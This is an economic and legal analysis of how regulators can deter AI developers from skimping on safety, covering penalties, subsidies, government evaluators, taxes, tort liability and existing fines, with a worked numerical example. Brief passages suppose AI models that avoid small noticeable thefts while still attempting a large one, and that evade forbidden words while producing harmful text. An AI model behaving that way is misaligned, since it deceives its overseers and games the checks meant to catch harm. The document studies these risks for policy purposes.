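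Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A risk cap can also block a safe system because its developer lacks the staff to write a long argument or openly admits uncertainty. A regulator can reduce these problems by using the cap to set capability thresholds and having inspectors test for those capabilities.

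Reviewers may still disagree, as they do in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommended plan. In the scenario, safety cases depend on studying a model before release. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use, so the AI's abilities could change after the study. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban.

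*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the plan gives no procedure for deciding what to prohibit, apart from the bargaining power of the countries involved. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present one, and invited better proposals. The objection is serious for a system of penalties because a developer cannot reliably avoid an offence that governments define only after seeing what the developer has done.

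### A price or a fixed limit

Once the regulator can measure safety work, it can charge firms for each missing unit or set a minimum that every firm must meet. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares these two approaches. If the regulator knew every cost, both could produce the same result. If costs turn out higher than it expected, a charge lets firms do less safety work, while a minimum makes them do the same amount at greater expense.

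The better choice depends on which rises more steeply, the cost of each extra unit of safety work or the harm from each missing one. In Weitzman's simplest case, the average advantage of a price over a fixed limit is

σ² × (s − h) / (2s²),

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of an extra unit, s is the steepness with which that cost rises, and h is the steepness with which the harm from a missing unit rises. A price is better if s is larger than h, and a limit is better if h is larger. The regulator's uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, because it affects both approaches equally unless it is correlated with the uncertainty about costs.

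Suppose a regulator sets a standard of 12 weeks of evaluation before a release and charges the developer $80 million for each missing week. The regulator expects the first week to cost the developer $10 million, the second $20 million, and so on. It therefore expects the developer to stop after eight weeks, since the ninth would cost more than the charge. If the true costs are twice as high, the developer will stop after four weeks. A fixed minimum of eight weeks would make it continue, at an extra cost of $520 million (100 + 120 + 140 + 160).

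If each week prevents $80 million of expected harm, the extra four weeks prevent only $320 million, so the fixed minimum wastes $200 million and the price is better. But suppose evaluators usually discover dangerous capabilities in the sixth week, and releasing a model before then adds $5,000 million of expected harm. Stopping after four weeks would then save the developer $520 million but expose everyone else to far greater expected harm. A fixed minimum is much safer when harm rises this steeply past a threshold.

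Christiano's small tax suits his view of the danger, in which losses grow in proportion to the share of output that a system diverts. People who fear a sudden catastrophe have more reason to want a fixed limit, though their case is somewhat weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If the decisive week is equally likely to be any of the eight from the third to the tenth, each of those weeks prevents $625 million of expected harm. Charging the developer that amount for each missing week would keep it evaluating through all eight, even at the doubled costs. The regulator can also set a fixed minimum where a jump in harm is most likely and charge for missing work above it.

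### Small and large breaches

If every breach carries the same penalty, a single line between safe and unsafe also fails to deter a developer that has already crossed it from going further. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler gave the example of a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. He argued for marginal deterrence, which means raising penalties with the seriousness of the offence so that an offender always has something to lose by going further.

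The invented developer could face the same choice. It could skip one evaluation, which would save $100 million and need no concealment, or skimp on everything for the full gain of $1,000 million. The detection probability would be 0.4 in both cases.

| $ million | Small breach | Large breach |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 100 | 1,000 |
| Concealment cost | 0 | 200 |
| Expected loss if every breach costs 2,000 | 800 | 800 |
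| Net result | −700 | 0 |
| Expected loss if penalties are 250 and 2,000 | 100 | 800 |
| Net result | 0 | 0 |

With the flat penalty, a developer that has already skipped one evaluation, perhaps by mistake, would be $700 million better off if it skimped on everything else too. Graded penalties remove that incentive, and in this example neither breach is profitable. The standard therefore has to distinguish degrees of skimping as well as set a minimum. If a late report already drew the heaviest penalty, the regulator could not threaten a larger one to discourage a dangerous release.

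### A developer that passes one test and fails another

In *The Frontier Scenario*, Unicorn tests a new model and finds its hacking ability just below the threshold for extra safeguards. Government evaluators, using tools that Unicorn's testers lack, find it above the threshold. The same thing could happen to the invented developer under a rule that requires a three-week hacking evaluation, or under one that allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that the model helps someone carry out an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage.

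The developer completes the three weeks and files an accurate report, so it passes the procedural test. For the risk test, it estimates ten serious attempts a year, a 1 per cent chance that its safeguards fail in each, and a 0.5 per cent chance that the attack then succeeds. The estimated risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is within the cap. The government's evaluators accept the first two figures, but their tests suggest a 4 per cent chance that the attack succeeds. That makes the risk 0.004, or 1 in 250, which is four times the cap.

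If "unsafe" means skipping a required procedure, the developer has committed no offence and can release the model. If it means exceeding the cap, the developer is in breach even though it did all the required work and saved nothing. A fine would be hard to justify because there was no skimping to deter, but the regulator could delay the release until the risk falls, and reserve fines for developers that hid a result or deliberately chose weak tools. Unicorn stops using its model internally, as its own framework requires, and tests it again with better methods. The regulator later adds a minimum standard for such methods to the required procedure for every developer.

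## Making safe work cheaper: subsidies, free oversight and required overhead

A regulator that has settled on a standard can try to shrink g before it sets any penalty. It could use either of Christiano's measures, supplying the oversight resource for free or requiring every project to use it, but it needs different information for each.

A regulator that supplies a resource such as free reviewers has to know what makes oversight expensive and whether the help reaches safety work. It does not have to search for projects, because a developer that wants free reviewers must apply, describe its models and let the reviewers in. A requirement costs taxpayers much less, but the regulator must find every project the rule covers, including those with good reason to hide, and check what each one does.

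Three American states have enacted laws on safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Such laws impose some overhead, since developers have to write a framework and follow it, but the overhead is small for a developer that promises little oversight in its framework.

Either measure becomes more expensive over time if the resource is human labour. Christiano points out on Arbital that the penalty for involving people grows as AI gets cheaper relative to human work. Suppose a service costs $95 in machine time and $5 in human review. If machine time falls to a tenth of its price, review rises from 5 to about 34 per cent of the total cost.

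### Free overseers and cash

Suppose the government lends the invented developer reviewers, evaluators and monitoring equipment worth $300 million a year. They replace the $100 million it would spend on staff, the $50 million on evaluations and $150 million of the $250 million on computing power. A developer that skimps can no longer save this money, because it never had to spend it. Its gain falls from $1,000 million to $700 million, and the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 0.40 to

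(700 − 200) / 2,000 = 0.25.

Now suppose the government pays the same $300 million in cash to any developer with a safety certificate. An honest developer collects it, but so does a cheat that nobody catches. By skimping, the cheat risks losing the cash only with probability p. If S is the subsidy, the condition for concealed skimping becomes

c + p(F + S) ≥ g,

so p must be at least (1,000 − 200) / (2,000 + 300), or about 0.35. The cash acts only as an addition to the penalty. To bring p down to 0.25 the government would have to pay $1,200 million, four times the value of the overseers. If it could not recover the money from a cheat, the cash would not lower p at all.

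Help in kind keeps its advantage only if the developer cannot turn it to other uses. A reviewer on the government's payroll is hard to divert and applies the same standard at every project, which helps with Dai's case of the lenient overseer. Computing power is much easier to divert. If a cheating developer uses the $150 million of monitoring capacity to train models, its gain rises again to $850 million. The government can prevent this by running the monitoring on its own machines.

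| Support worth $300 million a year | Detection probability needed | Audits per year at a hit rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cash, which a cheat loses if caught | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| In kind, but the cheat diverts the computing power | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| In kind, with no diversion | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The savings from fewer audits would hardly cover the cost of free overseers. They save about 0.19 audits a year, so one audit would have to cost $1,600 million before the saving matched the subsidy. Free overseers are more useful where auditors often miss what they are looking for. With a hit rate of 0.3, even yearly audits give a detection probability of only 0.3. That is too low to deter a developer that gets no subsidy or $300 million in cash, but high enough to deter one that gets $300 million of overseers.

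Free oversight cannot remove the $600 million that the developer gains by arriving earlier, because a three-week evaluation takes three weeks no matter who pays for it. If the government covered all $400 million that the developer saves by skimping, g would still be $600 million, and the necessary detection probability would be 0.20.

A requirement lowers g only where inspectors can easily confirm compliance, and g stays at $1,000 million for a developer that can evade the requirement without being detected. If payroll records and invoices reliably show whether the developer spent the $150 million on staff and evaluations, cheating can save only the other $850 million, and p falls to about 0.33.

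A certificate can also carry a reward other than money. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay damages to people they harm) when customers misuse their models. This costs the treasury nothing directly, but it could weaken deterrence, since damages are part of the penalty, F. Suppose $500 million of the invented developer's $2,000 million penalty is such damages, and the developer keeps its protection even after inspectors expose its cheating. The necessary detection probability then rises to 800 / 1,500, or 0.53. To prevent this, any developer that obtained its certificate by deceit would have to lose the protection retroactively.

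### Subsidies in a race

Unlike the analysis so far, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which rivals respond to a developer's subsidy. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. Its safety is the odds that it causes no disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one.

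The model has two production formulas:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B are the developer's productivity in each kind of work, and α and β describe how strongly results respond to more computing power. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

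When developers are identical, cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a fall in price leads a developer to buy four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. Performance doubles. The extra safety work would double safety too if performance stayed the same, but a more capable system is riskier, so safety is multiplied by 2 / 2^θ. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1, which lowers the chance of avoiding one from 90 to 86 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 93 per cent. A general subsidy for computing power could therefore make AI more dangerous even if every developer spent part of it on safety.

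Subsidizing one developer can also reduce safety, unless the subsidy is enormous. When one developer's computing power becomes cheap enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can put its resources into safety, and the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1. This holds only if the developer wants performance only to win. If it also values having more advanced AI sooner, it may keep prioritizing performance even without serious rivals. The government would also have to create something close to a monopoly, and smaller subsidies along the way may reduce safety.

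In the model, whether a subsidy does more good at the more cautious developer depends on the kind of caution. If that developer is cautious because it believes safety is harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidizing it does more good than subsidizing the rival, provided that their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer, the rival may be the better choice. The result also fails if every developer, including the losers, can cause a disaster.

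Alternatively, the cautious developer may expect to lose more from a disaster. In that case, subsidising its less cautious rival is safer for many of the values that Jensen and colleagues tried. A subsidy for the cautious developer puts the rival behind, so the rival cuts corners to catch up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for the added danger. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it takes the lead and can afford more safety work, while the cautious developer gives up less safety to compete than the rival would if it were behind.

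In a blog post on the same model, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen suspects that this result depends on rivals staying in the race. In this model, rivals always have a reason to buy at least a little performance, whereas in an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that cannot win drops out. Jensen and colleagues also did not prove their claims mathematically. They solved the model by computer for a finite set of values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. A government would need a fair idea of θ before acting on any of this, and θ is hard to measure.

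Conditions on the money can avoid some of these problems. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, Jensen compares several kinds of support:

| Measure | What the developer receives or loses | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| General subsidy | Cheaper computing power for any purpose | Roughly speaking, the least effective |
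| Safety-only subsidy | Cheaper inputs for safety research | Better than a general subsidy |
| Subsidy on a certificate | Support for all its spending if its plans meet a safety threshold | Can be much better than a safety-only subsidy |
| Penalty | A loss if it fails to meet the threshold | Can be much better than a safety-only subsidy |

The certificate depends on how safe the developer will be after it receives the money, so a developer cannot qualify on its good reputation and then use the subsidy to race. Jensen adds that developers might welcome even a severe penalty if each would prefer to work safely but fears that the others will not.

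This ranking seems to conflict with the running example, in which cash on a certificate deters cheating less than free overseers do. The difference comes from how well the auditor can tell which plans a developer will carry out. When p is 1, a cheat always loses the $300 million, so cash deters it as much as free overseers do. When p is lower, the cheat often keeps the cash. A safety-only subsidy has a different weakness, since a developer can accept it and move its own money from safety to performance.

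### Rewarding the careful or punishing the careless

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a race between two developers. Safe work costs money and proceeds at a speed of 1, while unsafe work is free and proceeds at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. Over many races, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

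The rewards and punishments in this model come from other developers. A careful developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate. It can also speed up a careful rival by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5). If the probability of disaster is above 78 per cent (1 − 1/(3s)), developers choose safe work without any incentive. If it is below 33 per cent (1 − 1/s), unsafe work is the better choice for everyone in the model. Between these values, developers skip the precautions even though they would be better off collectively if they all took them.

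In this middle range, punishment usually works at least as well as reward. It can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. A reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, developers that reward each other have the advantage over unsafe ones once the probability of disaster exceeds 44 per cent, instead of 78. But a developer that gives rewards always does worse than a careful one that accepts them and gives none, so few developers keep giving them. Public funding might solve that problem, though the model doesn't include a government.

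Rewards work better than punishment when the danger is low, because they allow fast development that benefits everyone, which strong punishment can stop. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and favour strong sanctions once the risk is clearly high.

The model's definition of low danger is hard to apply to advanced AI, because in the model a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. That is why a 33 per cent chance of disaster can look acceptable. If the disaster also harmed millions of outsiders, unsafe work would stop being the better choice at a far lower probability, and the range in which punishment does harm would shrink.

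### Money that developers would have spent anyway

A subsidy may replace spending that a developer had already planned. Suppose four developers like the one in the invented example each receive $300 million of free overseers, and three of them would have met the standard without help. The government then spends $1.2 billion to change what one developer does. The other three together have an extra $900 million to spend on training larger models, which could speed up the race.

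Free overseers lower g by replacing the developer's own spending, so the government cannot entirely avoid replacing that spending. But it can recover the money with a levy on all developers. The invented developer would pay $300 million, or 1.5 per cent of its $20 billion revenue, whether or not it used the overseers. Skimping would not reduce this bill, so g would still be $700 million. The levy turns free supply into required overhead, and the government needs to check only that developers pay it. Revenue is easier to verify than the quality of a safety review, but a developer with little revenue would pay little for the overseers it used.

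AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends tax credits for safety research and preference in government purchasing for systems verified as safe. But much research makes a model both safer and more useful, so a developer could relabel ordinary product work as safety research to collect the credit.

Paying for results avoids the need to sort spending into categories. Rehse and Valet (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose that the European Union set a series of safety milestones and pay a fixed sum to the first developer to reach each one. They argue that existing EU programmes mostly help companies build and use AI and do little to make it safe. A milestone might set a standard for the factual accuracy of a model's answers. It would also have to require a minimum level of performance, because otherwise a model that produces nothing could meet it.

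To set the size of a reward, officials would ask each developer for the smallest sum that would make it compete and how much it would pay for advanced chips. They would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be offered the price named by a developer with more expensive plans, which gives it a reason to answer honestly. Rehse and Valet accept that developers might misunderstand this scheme or collude to raise the rewards. They also warn that developers may learn to satisfy a safety measure without making their models safer, for example by having them avoid forbidden words while still producing harmful text.

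Such prizes could reduce the efficiency gap for everyone if winners had to publish their methods, an option that Rehse and Valet mention. The benefit could be large. In the earlier example, a developer could save about $1,420 million a year by switching off its filters, but only $60 million with better filters. No plausible supply of free reviewers would reduce g by that much. Prizes help less with safeguards that already exist but are expensive to run, because the prize pays for a discovery and the developer still pays the running costs.

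### The public supply of evaluators

Governments already provide some free oversight by testing models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It evaluates models for safety and capability, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment.

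Their budgets are small compared with the invented developer's needs. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. At that rate, paying for the developer's $300 million of overseers would take CAISI's entire budget for 30 years. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it would require.

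In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put Britain's AISI at almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, its American counterpart. By November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. These ratios imply that Britain spends roughly $60 million to $80 million a year on AISI.

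In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at about $161 million. The announcement does not specify how many years the money covers, so it is hard to compare with a yearly budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents.

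AISI's extra money seems to buy useful work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But neither body has direct regulatory powers, so a developer can take the free test and ignore the result. CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, which makes its work less useful to customers and regulators.

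More money will not quickly produce more evaluators. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. A Senate bill described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* would widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts. But if the government recruits them from developers' own safety teams, total oversight may hardly change. A cash subsidy could also change little, because developers might use it to outbid each other for the same people. Requiring developers to employ more reviewers would also raise reviewers' pay, or lead developers to hire people who cannot do the job.

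A shortage of free evaluators can undo the benefit of providing them, because developers have to wait. Each month of delay costs the invented developer $300 million. If busy evaluators hold up a release by one extra month, a developer that skips the evaluation gains another $300 million, the same amount that free evaluation had removed. This returns its gain from skipping, g, to $1,000 million and the detection probability needed to deter it to 0.40. A government with few evaluators should therefore assign them first to the checks that hold up releases, and leave developers to pay for monitoring that runs in the background.

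## Setting taxes and penalties

Even if a government paid for all the safety work, the hypothetical developer could still gain $600 million by releasing its model early. To cancel that gain, the government has to tax the skimping it can see and penalize the skimping it discovers later.

### Taxing open skimping

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. A factory that pays for the damage from its smoke will keep producing only while the extra output is worth more than the damage.

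A regulator could treat open skimping the same way. Suppose skimping gains a developer $1,000 million a year but adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of an accident that costs other people $10 trillion. The tax equals the expected harm, $2,000 million a year, so the developer will do the safety work. If the added chance is only 1 in 20,000, the tax falls to $500 million, and the developer will pay it and go on skimping. This result is acceptable under the Pigouvian rule, because on average the developer gains more than others lose. A regulator that wants every developer to meet the standard has to charge at least g.

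*Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) shows that charging for the damage and charging just enough to deter are both special cases of a general rule. Under that rule, the punishment equals the net cost of lowering it just enough that one more offence occurs. That cost may be more or less than the damage.

To charge for the harm, a regulator needs the probability of a disaster that has never happened, whereas to charge g it needs an estimate that an auditor can at least partly check against the developer's accounts. But when the harm is large, a harm-based tax leaves more room for error in estimating g. At $2,000 million, it would still deter the developer if g turned out to be $1,600 million, while a tax of $1,000 million would not.

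Neither tax applies to concealed skimping, and a higher tax may even lead developers to hide it. Suppose audits are weak, with a detection probability of 0.3, so hiding costs the developer $800 million on average. If the tax is $700 million, the developer skimps openly, pays the tax and keeps $300 million of its $1,000 million gain. If the government raises the tax to $1,000 million, the developer hides its skimping instead and keeps $200 million on average. It does no more safety work than before, and officials no longer know which work went unchecked. Until its audits improve, a government might do better to keep the tax just under $800 million.

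### Heavy penalties and rare audits

A government can deter concealed skimping by raising the chance of detection or the penalty. The economist Gary Becker compared the costs of these two approaches in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If they care only about average gains and losses, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged, but the government spends less on police and courts. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders is to make detection extremely rare and the punishment extremely heavy.

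Fines suit this policy because they cost society very little. The offender's loss is somebody else's revenue, while a prison sentence costs the prisoner and the taxpayer alike. Applied to the invented developer, Becker's argument gives these figures, with a hit rate of 0.8:

| Penalty, F | Detection probability needed | Average time between audits |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 million | 0.40 | 2 years |
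| $8,000 million | 0.10 | 8 years |
| $20,000 million | 0.04 | 20 years |
| $80,000 million | 0.01 | 80 years |

An audit every 80 years is far too rare for an industry that changes every few months, and Becker didn't think extreme rarity was right for every offender. Rare but severe punishment works even better on people who dislike risk, but worse on people who enjoy it. He cited statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that changing the chance of conviction had more effect than changing the punishment by the same percentage. In his theory, this implies that the offenders liked risk, in which case the best detection probability is usually well above zero. Studies of burglars and car thieves are weak evidence about AI companies, but a founder who has staked everything on being first may not be especially afraid of a small chance of ruin.

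### Penalties that developers cannot pay

Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, Becker's exchange stops working once the penalty exceeds W, the value of the assets that a court can reach. The detection probability has to be at least

(g − c) / (the smaller of F and W).

Suppose the invented developer has $10,000 million of such assets. A penalty of $80,000 million then costs it only $10,000 million, so p has to be at least 0.08, which requires an audit every ten years. A start-up with the same g and c but only $500 million left in the bank would skimp even if detection were certain. Some companies can lower W deliberately. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites work by Che and Spier on how firms may structure their finances to shield assets from claims.

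After a catastrophe, there might be no solvent company left to pay a penalty and no court to enforce it, so a penalty that applies only then may not deter developers. The government therefore has to penalise skimping on safety itself, before any disaster.

A regulator can also use penalties that don't depend on how much cash the developer has. If it delays a release by three months, the hypothetical developer loses $900 million of future profit. The delay also takes away the time that the developer skimped on safety to save.

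### More money spent on hiding

A developer that faces a heavier penalty has more reason to avoid being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studied offenders who can pay to reduce their chances of being caught and fined. He found that because of these costs, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best.

The running example shows how replacing audits with higher penalties, as Becker suggests, could go wrong. Suppose audits contribute 0.35 to the detection probability and tip-offs from staff contribute 0.05, for a total of 0.40. The developer can stop the tip-offs by spending an extra $300 million, perhaps on bonuses and secrecy agreements. With a penalty of $2,000 million, stopping them would reduce its expected penalty by only 0.05 × 2,000 = $100 million, so the developer doesn't do it, and skimping just fails to pay.

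Now the regulator raises the penalty to $8,000 million and cuts back its audits until they contribute only 0.05. The total detection probability is 0.10, so the expected penalty is still $800 million. But silencing the staff now saves the developer $400 million. If it does so, its costs are

200 + 300 + 0.05 × 8,000 = $900 million,

and it gains $100 million by skimping. The regulator has saved money on audits and lost the deterrent.

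The cost of concealment can help the regulator, since in Christiano's test it counts towards making skimping unprofitable. If the total cost is high enough to deter everybody, nobody spends money on concealment. Money is wasted when some developers skimp anyway and pay lawyers and engineers to hide it. Regulators can limit this waste by making evidence hard to suppress, for example by protecting people who report skimping.

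### Penalties that nobody wants to impose

Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. In the eighteenth century, English law prescribed death for many minor crimes, but people were seldom executed for them. When severity lowers the chance of conviction, a heavier penalty may deter less. If the invented developer faces a penalty of $8,000 million and a detection probability of 0.1, but courts impose the penalty in only half of the proven cases, its expected loss is $400 million. With the $200 million it spends on hiding, its total expected cost is $600 million, which is less than it gains by skimping.

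Punishing can also hurt the punisher. *Audit Games* by Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) models organisations that inspect their own staff. The inspector chooses where to look and how heavily to punish, and heavier punishments do the inspector more harm. For instance, a hospital that heavily fines employees for looking at patients' records may end up with a fearful and less productive workforce. A government that relies on a developer's models for its own work, or sees the company as a national champion, has similar reasons to hold back, and the developer probably knows this.

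The "penalty ceiling" in Bauer's paper limits the damages that companies agree to in private contracts, not the fines that a legislature sets. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, English judges have refused to enforce a damages clause if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer models a market in which AI providers promise large payments if their human backup fails. Courts will enforce these promises only if they see an interest worth protecting, and that interest exists only if people in the market expect enforcement. Expectations can therefore settle on a high ceiling or on one that allows only compensation. In one simulation, withdrawing insurance for long enough lowers the ceiling to compensation, and it is still there 30 periods after the insurance returns.

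Bauer's paper supports, but only by analogy, the idea that severe penalties depend on courts remaining willing to enforce them. Bauer calibrated the model instead of estimating it, knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question, and runs a compliance firm. The paper would be more directly relevant if a cloud company or a large customer wrote a penalty for skimping into its contract with a developer. Bauer says American contract law leaves less room than English law for sums above compensation, so such a clause could not easily replace a public fine.

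### Punitive damages for near misses

A regulator can impose any of these penalties only after an inspector finds the skimping. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would also make developers pay when their AI causes small-scale harm. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would be impossible. He would therefore have courts charge developers for that risk in smaller cases, by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

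According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong summary of the proposal, the extra damages would apply only if the accident was small enough for the company to pay for and was related to a larger danger that nobody could insure. They would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger.

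As a rough illustration, suppose skimping on safety adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. It also adds 1 in 50 to the yearly chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage. Ordinary damages would cost the developer an average of $2 million a year, which is tiny compared with the $1 billion it gains by skimping. To charge the developer for the expected harm from the disaster as well, a court would have to add $50 billion ($1 billion / 0.02) to the damages for each near miss.

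That is two and a half years of the developer's revenue and five times the assets assumed above, so the developer could not pay it. If near misses were ten times as common, the sum would be $5,000 million, which it could pay. The proposal is therefore most useful for dangers that cause frequent near misses. In the discussion below the summary, Weil agrees that his scheme would not work well if developers expected near misses to be rare.

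Weil also acknowledges that a developer might prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. For example, it could train a model not to attempt small thefts that people would notice, but the model would still attempt a large one. He proposes making the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. A court would need good technical evidence to judge that, and the developer would hold most of it.

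American law would have to change. A victim now usually has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts do not consider whether reasonable care would have meant not building the system at all. Weil favours strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities and could extend it to some AI systems.

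Changing the rules for punitive damages is harder, because the law requires malice or recklessness and no court has based such damages on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make this change, and that legislatures could announce the rule before the first accident. If AI advanced very quickly, the first court cases might end too late to influence anyone.

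Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could then train or release a model only after convincing an insurer that the risk was acceptable. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would have reason to be cautious even if the developer's managers thought the danger was imaginary. Harvard College (2026) listed the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in its notice of a talk by Weil in February. However, insurers may not want to sell these policies. Bauer reports that exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Compulsory insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell a policy.

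Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see a smaller role for lawsuits, as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, the risk that developers impose on others. Strict liability does have the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which safety procedures are adequate. But audits can reveal skimping before it hurts anyone, and that may be the only chance to penalise it when a danger gives few warnings.

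### The fines in force

Legislatures have chosen much smaller penalties than these. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that supply general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the company must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, and the maximum fine is 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* specifies that the turnover is that of the whole group, so a developer cannot shrink the fine by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

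For the invented developer, 3 per cent of revenue is $600 million. If the fine were its only loss, the detection probability would have to be

(1,000 − 200) / 600 = 1.33,

which is impossible. Even if the Commission caught the developer every year, hiding and fines together would cost it $800 million, and it would still come out $200 million ahead. The free overseers worth $300 million from the earlier example would lower the necessary probability to 500 / 600, or 0.83. Yearly audits with a hit rate of 0.8 would just miss it.

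The EU fine could deter a developer that skimped only to save costs. If g were only the $400 million of saved costs, the detection probability would have to be 0.33, which means an audit about every two and a half years. The maximum fine is too low mainly because a developer can also make money by releasing first.

American state fines are far smaller. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as agreed between Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

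| Law | Largest fine for the invented developer | Detection probability needed | Largest g deterred if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 1.33 (impossible) | $800 million |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 800 (impossible) | $201 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 800 (impossible) | $201 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 267 (impossible) | $203 million |

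The same test applies to Illinois's SB 315. At these values of g and c, no fine below $800 million can deter the developer by itself, however good the audits are. A state could combine fines for several violations, but California would have to be certain of proving 800 violations every year to reach that sum.

The state fines may be adequate for some of what those laws require. A developer saves very little by failing to publish a document or report an incident, so a $1 million fine could easily outweigh that benefit, but it won't outweigh the benefit of skipping months of safety work.

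It is too early to know how large the fines under these laws will be in practice. The Commission could not fine suppliers of general-purpose models before August 2026, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The calculations above use the maximum fines, and regulators often impose less.

### Losses beyond the fine

F can include lost profit as well as a fine, because Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the invented developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, or $5,000 million a year, and keeps 40 per cent of that as profit. A six-month withdrawal would cost it $1,000 million. Adding this to the maximum fine raises F to $1,600 million and lowers the necessary detection probability to 0.5. If the withdrawal lasts a year, F is $2,600 million and the probability is 0.31.

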